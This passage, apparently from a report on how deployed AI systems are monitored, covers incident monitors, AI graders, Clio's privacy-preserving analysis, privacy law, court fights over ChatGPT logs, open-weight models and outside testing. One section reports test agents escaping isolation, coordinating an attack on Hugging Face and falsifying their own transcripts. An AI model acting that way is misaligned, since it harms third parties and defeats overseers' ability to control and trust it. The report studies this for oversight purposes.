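Most of these incidents also differed from the council's wrong answers. Chen and colleagues sorted a smaller set of severe incidents by their main symptom. Poor performance, such as slow or failed requests, accounted for 49.8%, failed deployments for 35.7% and invalid output for 14.5%. Invalid output included low-quality answers and faults in the filters meant to block harmful content. Users often identified and reported it, which suggests that monitors do worse on wrong answers than on incidents overall.

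Among alarms raised by monitors, 11.0% were false for generative AI, compared with 3.8% for other services. The generative AI alarms therefore had a precision of 89%, far above the 0.1% of the invented medicine classifier. One reason is that many monitors watch for events that software can count. In one example from the study, a monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's requests fail within an hour, which doesn't require judging whether any answer is true.

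Part of the gap between generative AI and other services may exist because the generative AI products were newer. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other companies. The records are also more than two years old, and monitoring may have improved since. They are good evidence that Microsoft's early monitors missed many failures that people noticed, but we can't use them to estimate the miss rate for a hiring tool or a benefits assistant.

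### AI models as graders

Software can easily count failed requests, but judging an answer used to require a person. A company can now have a language model grade each conversation against written criteria, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to combine such grading with human review. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring.

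An AI grader can apply criteria that are hard to turn into a keyword search, such as "discourages someone who may be eligible". Statistically, though, it is another classifier, with its own error rates and the same problem with rare failures. Rewording the criteria can change those error rates. The grader may also share the weaknesses of the model it grades. If both have wrongly learned that two medicines are safe together, the grader will pass a dangerous answer that recommends combining them.

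An investigation in the summer of 2026 relied on AI graders to review a very large set of records. In July, OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. For the test, it launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use.

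OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They describe their work in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and nearly 40 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

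The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, picked out examples and wrote summaries. Their output ran to well over a thousand pages, which was itself a lot to read. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but found that short extracts made little sense without context.

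AI grading can be uncertain, as several of the results show. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which three to six were real. A search for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts put the share at 20% or more, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put it at about 50%. Another search found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified some entries but missed others, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

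The analysis agents also made mistakes that Wijk and colleagues did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. It was also one of the models under investigation. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught one. Mother Jones quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

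These doubts affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the message board comes largely from a simple text search, which anyone with the transcripts could repeat. The number that joined the attack comes from an AI grader, as do most of the conclusions about the agents' motives. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the graders' errors, but they also say that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

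The investigators found a good way to measure how much of the activity their transcripts covered. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to the agents that wrote them. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six of the 15, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by searching for any use of the board. With these, an analysis agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and found a likely author for another six.

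This check worked because the message board was a second record of the same events. A company with an ordinary chatbot usually has only the conversations. To estimate how many failures its classifier misses, the company has to read a random sample of the conversations the classifier did not flag, where failures are even rarer than in all traffic.

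## Privacy limits on keeping and reading records

Most of the unflagged conversations a company has to sample contain nothing wrong, but many contain things the user has told nobody else. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may explain what each one is for, how much they take and what happened last time. A reviewer needs those details to judge the answer, but they are also what the user would least like a stranger to read.

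### What privacy law lets a company keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, and the UK has a similar law. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for a stated purpose. The vendor behind the council's benefits assistant needs to know a resident's savings to answer her question, but probably not her name. Without names, though, nobody can check which of the residents the assistant misled went on to claim benefits.

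Purpose limitation bars a company from reusing data in ways incompatible with its reason for collecting them. If the vendor stores conversations to fix faults, it can't simply pass them to the council's fraud investigators. The GDPR is more lenient towards research and statistics with safeguards, so a study of how often the assistant gives wrong answers would be easier to justify.

The GDPR also forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than the purpose requires, though it sets no general time limit in days. People can demand erasure in many situations, but there are exceptions for legal claims and for legal duties, such as the AI Act's requirement to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

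Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health, religion and ethnic origin. These rules protect the hotel chain's job applicants from misuse of this data, but they also make it harder to check whether the chain's agent rejects more people from one ethnic group. The AI Act makes a narrow exception for detecting bias.

Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, so companies have a strong reason to remove names. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) summarises the tests for anonymity in draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under these tests, nobody should be able to single out one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about that person. Conversations can fail these tests without containing a name, because a description such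 as "a night manager with eleven years' experience in a town with two hotels" fits very few people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes or publish only totals.

### Contracts and designs that leave nothing to read

Business customers often want more protection than the law gives them. Under a zero-retention contract, the model company doesn't store prompts and answers after replying. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, excludes trusted organisations with such contracts even from its safety investigations, according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Privacy promises to business customers may also stop companies from sharing logs with others, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

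Technical designs can also keep a company from reading conversations. A phone or laptop can run a small model on its own, so the conversation never leaves the device. Larger models need a server, which normally has to decrypt a message before the model can answer it. Some services therefore run the model inside a sealed part of the server's hardware, designed so that the company's staff can't read what passes through.

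| Limit | What it removes from view | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after a set period | Slow harms, and the evidence behind late complaints | Everyone in the log, including people the user wrote about |
| Purpose limits | Patterns that appear only when someone combines records collected for different reasons | People who gave information for one reason and could suffer from another use |
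| Zero retention | Most of the model company's view of that customer's use | The customer's clients or patients, and its trade secrets |
| On-device processing | The whole conversation, for everyone but the device's owner | The user, against the company, hackers and lawsuits |
| Sealed servers | What the conversation contains, though not its time or size | The user, against the company's staff and anyone who breaks into its systems |

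A zero-retention customer can still keep its own log, but a hotel chain that uses a model to screen job applicants, for example, would see only its own applicants. If the same fault affected one applicant at each of 50 employers, it would look like 50 unrelated complaints, and the model company would have no records that would show the connection.

### How Clio studies conversations without showing them

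Where a company does keep conversations, it can have software read them and show people only the totals. Clio, which Anthropic described publicly in December 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights, was an early system of this kind. It works in five main steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. A message from a woman in a named village about her heart tablets might become "asks whether two medicines are safe together".
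2. **Cluster.** Software turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the descriptions that lie closest together.
3. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
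5. **Check.** Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information. That includes anything that could identify a 15-person business or a village of 100 people.

Clio shows analysts a map of topics with the size of each. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, whereas a person spending two minutes on each would need nearly two years. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Their audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries.

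Clio can also find misuse that no reviewer would notice in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked innocent on its own, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had been flagging harmless requests for CV advice and missing translations of sexually explicit text.

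For safety work, however, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. It can link the results to individual accounts, and a small number of authorised staff may read conversations flagged for breaking its rules. Outsiders get only results with the details removed.

Independent researchers doubt that even this version is safe. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic considers an attack of this kind on its real service possible but impractical. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from data it planned to publish, and they couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed too weak an attacker.

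### What company studies disclose

Most of what the public knows about chatbot use comes from studies of this type, which report what people ask for and how often. In Anthropic's 2024 sample of a million conversations, more than 10% were about web and mobile app development. Rao and colleagues also cite a study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and others, which likewise published only aggregate results.

In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR choose their own research questions, and each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic reports that the Stanford team found people handing over tasks that affect others or are hard to undo in more than half of conversations. The teams may publish results that embarrass the company, and Anthropic has released the data it gave them.

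Nobody outside Anthropic can compare those data with the conversations behind them. The Stanford result depends on Claude's judgement of which tasks were consequential, and Clio's published accuracy figures cover only the sorting of topics. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if asked to find one, and that Claude's summaries can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common harms are.

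Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's choice of what to leave out. It withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly to avoid publicising ways round its safeguards. It also dropped one question from the Oxford study because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading summaries. Both decisions sound reasonable, but the researchers could not check them. None of the studies included Team, Enterprise or API customers, so readers can learn little from them about the hiring tools and benefits assistants that organisations build on Claude.

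### Why totals hide rare harms

Suppose the medicine chatbot's developer publishes only clusters of at least 50 conversations. One conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous answer, so a sample of 250,000 would include two or three. Even if the software grouped these into their own cluster, it would be too small to publish.

A sample of five million conversations would contain about 50 dangerous answers, but they would probably still go unnoticed. Software that groups conversations by topic would put them in a cluster of about 100,000 conversations about medicines. The cluster's title might be "checks whether medicines are safe together", which is accurate but wouldn't show that some of the answers were dangerous.

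The developer could instead have the model check every conversation for whether the assistant called a dangerous combination safe. Clio would then be working as a classifier, and like any classifier it would raise false alarms when failures are rare. People would have to read the flagged conversations to find the few real failures, but the privacy rules forbid this. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events.

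Readers can still infer small counts that a report leaves out. In Anthropic's example, if 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, anyone can work out that the remaining one showed high frustration. The company doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. This will protect users better but hide more rare cases.

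Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a minimum size. The idea is to add enough random noise to a result that it would look much the same with or without any one person. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

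A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose the council wants to publish how many residents its assistant wrongly discouraged last year, counting each resident once, and the true number is 100. It chooses ε = 0.5 and adds a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The published figure will be within 6 of the truth 95% of the time, because exp(−6/2) is about 5%. Adding or removing one woman changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most exp(0.5), or 1.65. A neighbour who thought it 50% likely that she was among the 100 could become at most 62% sure after seeing the figure.

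The noise barely affects a count of 100, but a count of three might come out anywhere from −3 to 9. The protection also weakens with each new result about the same people. After ten such counts, the values of ε add up to 5 and the factor rises from 1.65 to 148. The method doesn't correct wrong labels either, so a classifier's false alarms are still included in the protected count.

Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to Clio's detailed written summaries. Annamalai and colleagues mention a newer system, Urania, that offers formal privacy guarantees, and argue that Anthropic's planned fixes won't be enough without such guarantees.

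### Conversations that users donate

Users can choose to share conversations that a company is not allowed to share. WildChat is a public dataset of conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot and agreed to let researchers collect what they wrote. Anyone can read the full text and check claims against it. The three outside teams used WildChat to test their questions before applying them to Claude conversations.

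Donated conversations can differ from a company's own traffic because of who chooses to donate. According to Anthropic, WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when applied to Claude traffic. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image prompts in WildChat, and more people testing what the models could do in LMSYS, another public collection.

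Donated conversations are likely to leave out people with something to hide and employees who have promised confidentiality. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users discuss a serious health problem, and 1% of them donate a conversation, compared with 10% of other users. Health problems would appear in only 0.2% of the donated conversations, a tenth of the true share. Collecting more donations in the same way would not correct this. Donors also can't consent for other people whose information they share, such as a father whose savings his daughter discussed with the chatbot.

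### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. The order did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements, and OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

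As Lee recounts in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed handing over only those that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The remaining conversations mattered because OpenAI relies on fair use, a defence that depends partly on whether a copy harms the market for the original. Even a conversation that quotes no article might show that someone used ChatGPT instead of a newspaper.

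Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found them adequately protected by the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order governing the evidence. He also noted that users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations, unlike people whose phones are tapped. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It therefore omits many of the conversations that users most wanted to keep private.

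The dispute grew in March 2026, when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, claiming that OpenAI already had searchable logs without identifying details and forced them to settle for the sample by misdescribing those logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also accuse it of deleting conversations. The New York Times (2026), itself a plaintiff, acknowledges that much of the testimony they rely on is blacked out in the public file. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its search tools or violating the preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment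 ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

If the publishers are right about the searchable logs, OpenAI could have given outsiders a much better view of ChatGPT than it claimed. The case also shows that a company keeping users' conversations for safety can't promise that nobody will read them for another reason, because a court may order it to hand them over.

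### Protection or surveillance

The argument for monitoring AI systems to protect people is strongest after a disaster. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content, but did not tell the police because it saw no "imminent and credible" risk. The shooter later used a second account. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs are now suing OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

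OpenAI had the record in this case and found it eight months before the attack. The central complaint is about what the company did next, so the case is a stronger argument for a clearer duty to act than for keeping more data. The case also exposed the conversations themselves, because on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of the chat material in the lawsuits into the public record. She allowed redactions only for weapon-making instructions and one name, and left the parties to propose cuts to an appendix containing the full logs.

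Critics who see monitoring as surveillance worry that a lower threshold would also catch innocent people. If every flag from a classifier as error-prone as the one for medicines went to the police, they would receive about 10,000 innocent conversations a day. People with violent or suicidal thoughts might then stop confiding in a chatbot.

Consent doesn't settle the argument either. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of six chatbots and found that providers use people's conversations for training by default and for many other purposes at their own discretion. Few people read such terms, and when a daughter types in details of her father's savings, he has not agreed to the terms at all.

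Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for both checking an assistant's answers and identifying dangerous users. Finding out that an assistant misstates a savings rule requires the question and answer but rarely the user's identity, whereas reporting a dangerous user to the police requires a name. Purpose limits could separate the two activities by giving each its own staff, access rules and deletion dates. Anthropic uses the same software for both, and users cannot tell which kind of analysis included their conversations.

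## AI use that leaves no record with a developer

Privacy rules and court orders apply only to records that somebody holds. Much AI use leaves no record with the company that built the model, or leaves one that the company can't connect to the decision the model affected.

Suppose three people give benefits advice to residents of the invented council's area. The first works for a small charity and runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on her office computer. The second works for another charity and runs a copy of the same model that a stranger altered and re-uploaded. The third is a council officer who pastes residents' letters into a chatbot on his personal account. Each adviser repeats a mistake made by the AI to an eligible resident, who then gives up her claim.

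| Who might hold a record | Open-weight model | Altered copy | Personal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Nothing | Nothing | The conversation, but not its link to the council |
| Download site | A request for the file | A request for the copy, under the stranger's name | Nothing |
| Host | Nothing, unless the charity rents a server | Nothing, unless the charity rents a server | Whatever the developer stores on its computers |
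| Employer | Conversations, if the software saves them | Conversations, if the software saves them | At most, visits to the chatbot's website |

### Models on private computers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of ways to release a model, from models no outsider can use, through models people use over a connection to the developer, to models published with their weights, code and training data. Once the first adviser has downloaded the weights, she can disconnect her computer from the internet and keep using the model. The developer can't count her questions or correct or withdraw her copy.

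Download records show only that someone fetched a model's files. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts any request for those files as a download. A bank might download a model once and give it to all its staff, while automatic software tests might fetch a small model thousands of times without anyone asking it a question. Lambert and Brand counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. They find that downloads correlate strongly with the other available signs of use, so use has probably grown, even if the total is a poor measure of how much use there is.

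In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tried to remove some of the noise by counting only one download per user per day. For many of their results, they also ignored models more than a year old, which outdated software often keeps loading automatically. Such choices affect the results. Both studies found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones by August 2025, but Longpre and colleagues gave Chinese developers 17.1% of the past year's downloads, while their share in Lambert and Brand's totals is 56% of all downloads up to March 2026. The two figures cover different periods and different models. Longpre and colleagues included image and speech models, and in that ranking they credited a repackaged copy to whoever had repackaged it.

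Traffic counts come closer to measuring use than download counts do. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, reports how much text each model handles. Alibaba's Qwen models lead in downloads, but DeepSeek's lead among open models on OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues distrust these figures because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users. It also has no data on the use of models that people run on their own computers.

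Some private computers are visible from outside because their owners have left them open to the internet. Researchers for SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* worked with the company Censys to scan for computers running Ollama, a program for running models privately. Over 293 days they found 175,000, of which 23,000 accounted for most of the activity (Arghire, 2026, *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*). A one-day count in Censys' *Ollama Drama* found only 21,100. Both numbers could be right, since a machine online for a week would add to the first but probably not the second. Such a scan shows that a machine is running a model, but not what its users ask. It also misses computers behind a firewall, which probably include the charity's.

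### Copies that other people alter

Many people who repackage a model only want to make it smaller or faster. Three organisations that do this accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Others remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them.

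Copying makes removal much less effective. One of the three largest redistributors has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that further copies remain elsewhere. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its model has the same problem, because it has no list of who holds copies and no way to update those copies.

The best public evidence of how people use altered models comes from the applications they build. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended one of these models. A language model classed 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but it did so in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not measure its accuracy. Published code also shows only that someone wrote a tool, not how many people use it, if any.

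### Personal accounts at work

The council officer's conversation does reach the chatbot's developer. It could even appear in a study like Anthropic's, but as one person's question about savings, with no sign that a council was using AI to advise residents. The council has no copy of it. Its network records may show that he visited the site if he used a work computer, but not if he used his phone.

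Security companies use network records of this kind to estimate how common the practice is. In Netskope's data for October 2024 to October 2025, 47% of employees who used generative AI did so through personal accounts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). Harmonic, another security company, calculated that 64.5% of activity on personal and free accounts was for work, according to TechRadar's *Every organization is pouring money into AI right now*. The two figures can't be used to check each other, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of activity. Both companies sell products that address the problem.

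Surveys can reach people who use their phones, but the results depend heavily on the question. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 76% had found their own AI tools and used them for work, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. That doesn't necessarily mean they broke a rule, since 52% in the same survey said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free ones. In a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, 59% said they used AI tools their company had not formally approved, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations and put use without oversight from the IT department at up to one-third.

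Fortune (2025) reports an MIT study in which employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools, although only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The 90% figure counts companies rather than people, so it could include a company where most staff never used a chatbot. The study relied on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, who may not know how their staff use AI.

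### Watermarks

A developer can also try to make AI-written text recognisable wherever it ends up, for example with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words. Suppose the software uses a secret key to mark half of the possible words as "preferred" at each step, and nudges the model to choose one 60% of the time. In a 1,000-word text, a human writer would use between about 470 and 530 preferred words by chance and the model about 600, so anyone with the key could tell them apart. In a 50-word reply, the human range would be about 18 to 32 and the model would average 30, so the count would be weak evidence of which wrote it.

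Rao and colleagues cite research warning that users may easily remove watermarks from AI-generated text, and other work that finds watermarks unreliable. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the words, and can leave the watermark out. Even a perfect watermark wouldn't help the resident if the adviser read the answer to her over the phone.

### Estimating how much text is AI-made

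Even without a watermark, researchers can estimate how much of a large body of writing is AI-made, because language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 1.1% of AI sentences. If it appears in 0.3% of the sentences in a collection, about a fifth of them are probably AI-made, because (0.3 − 0.1) / (1.1 − 0.1) = 0.2.

The full method, which *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) applies to research papers, uses many words at once. For each sentence *x*ᵢ, it calculates the probability *P*(*x*ᵢ) that human writing would produce those words and the probability *Q*(*x*ᵢ) that AI writing would. It then chooses the AI share α that maximises

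Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*ᵢ) + α*Q*(*x*ᵢ)].

*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports an error below 3.5% when estimating the AI share of mixtures where that share was known. Light proofreading by AI raised the estimate by only about one percentage point, while restructuring a text with AI produced estimates of around 50%. The comparison texts must match the writers' country and field, because vocabulary that is ordinary in one may look like AI writing in another. To check for this, *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) runs the method on papers from 2021, before chatbots were common.

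A recent estimate for the web uses AI-text detectors instead. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran one detector on every page and a second on pages containing English. Because very little AI-written text existed before 2022, they treated flags on those older pages as mostly false alarms and used them to estimate false-positive rates for different kinds of page. They used texts of known origin to measure how much AI writing the detectors caught. They then corrected the results for false positives and missed AI text, and weighted the sample to match the archive.

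By one estimate, about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites.

The interval is probably too narrow. In tests on languages other than English, the main detector caught only 36.3% of AI-generated texts from 2023-era models. More than half of the non-English pages are in languages that the tests didn't cover. On real web pages, the second detector did little better than chance. If the detectors catch text from newer models at a different rate, the estimate depends on an assumption about that rate. The large rise since 2022 is much better supported than the exact figure. The estimate also covers only pages of at least 500 characters that Common Crawl can reach, so it leaves out most social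 media posts.

These methods work for populations because errors that are unpredictable in one document can have a stable average across thousands. In Visokay and colleagues' data, the main detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language. If that rate still holds and the detector catches 72.5% of AI text, as it did in the English tests, only about 39 of every 100 such pages it flags would contain AI text. A researcher can use that proportion to correct the total, but can't tell which pages those are. Word frequencies have the same limit, because the word in the earlier example would most likely be missing from a 40-sentence essay whether a person or an AI wrote it.

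Some detectors produce far fewer false positives. Pangram 4, a commercial product, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. A flag from such a detector is therefore stronger evidence of AI use, but an error rate for web pages may not apply to fiction. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, Visokay and colleagues report no conclusive finding, and an average error rate can't settle whether AI was used in that story.

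### Inspecting a model and observing its use

The main objection to open-weight models in this context is that they escape monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that they enable "unique forms of unmonitorable misuse". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Defenders reply that outsiders can inspect open-weight models but not closed ones.

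Both sides are right, because one is talking about inspecting a model and the other about observing its use. Inspecting a model means examining its internals or running it on chosen inputs, while observing its use means finding out what people asked it, what it answered and what happened next. A researcher could download the first adviser's model, ask it about savings 10,000 times and measure how often it gets the rule wrong. She could repeat the test on the same file years later, whereas a closed model might have changed by then. But neither test would tell her how many residents the adviser had turned away.

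Inspectors can also check a model for tampering. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a free tool that examines a model's internal activity for signs of altered safety training. But inspectors have to know which copy people are using, and the weights alone aren't always enough. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and their success relied heavily on samples of its training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

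I think the objection is strongest for people who want to hide what they are doing, since they won't keep a log for anyone to read. It is weaker for organisations. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can record every conversation, and may have more control over those records than a customer of a closed service. But nobody can see use across organisations, which is also true under a zero-retention contract. If one charity found that the model misstated the savings rule and published the error, anyone could confirm it on the downloaded model, but nobody would have a list of the other charities to warn.

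## Testing deployed systems from outside, and the law that restricts it

A researcher can't download a closed AI system, but she can often open an account, use the system like any other customer and record its answers. Outside testing of this kind needs no access to other people's conversations, so it avoids most of the privacy problems of reading logs. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, credit independent researchers with finding weaknesses in how models handle less widely used languages. Others found ways to remove a model's safety training with the developer's own customisation tools. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.)

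### How outside tests work

The simplest design is a pair of matched queries that differ in only one trait. To check the hotel chain's hiring agent, a tester could submit many CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. If the agent shortlists the men more often, the name caused the difference, because nothing else changed. But a name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, so the tester should use many names for each group.

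Some failures appear only in longer conversations. Testers look for them by inventing users with different backgrounds and opinions and having a script or a second language model play each one. One simulated resident might ask the council's benefits assistant about savings and accept the first answer, while another might object that the money is in a joint account and ask again.

Testers can reach a chatbot in two main ways. With automated browsing, software opens the website, types messages and saves the replies. This tests the product people use, but it is slow and websites often block it. The developer's programming interface, or API, lets software send requests straight to the model. It is faster and gives the tester more control, but it may leave out features of the finished product.

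### How many queries a test needs

Even a fair system will treat two groups slightly differently by chance. To detect a real difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of queries needed in each group is about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The usual choice for *z*₁ is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Suppose the hiring agent shortlists 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The first factor is 2.8² = 7.84, the second is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The tester therefore needs about 1,560 applications in each group, or 3,120 in total.

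| Rates in the two groups | Queries needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 380 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 47.5% | 6,260 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 9,370 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of queries needed. The last row shows how many queries it would take to detect that the council's assistant wrongly discourages one group of residents twice as often as another, at rates of one in 200 and one in 400.

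The formula treats the two groups as separate samples, but testing matched pairs can take far fewer queries. Suppose the agent gives both versions of a CV the same result in 90% of pairs, and shortlists only the man in 7.5% and only the woman in 2.5%. The gap is still five percentage points, but about 310 pairs would be enough to detect it. This advantage disappears if the agent often gives identical applications different results.

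A tester who checks many traits needs more data. If she tests 20 traits and none of them matters, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, she would need nearly 3,000 applications per group instead of 1,560.

Testing long conversations multiplies the work again. If each of the 3,120 queries became a conversation with ten user messages, the tester would have to send 31,200 messages, which would take more than ten months at 100 messages a day from one account.

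### What the results leave open

A matched test can show that a name changed the result, but not why. The preference might come from the hiring agent's training or from a standing instruction the vendor wrote. Refusals are also hard to explain from outside, and each possible cause would need a different repair. Longpre and colleagues point out that a tester can't tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model generated the refusal or the website cut off the reply.

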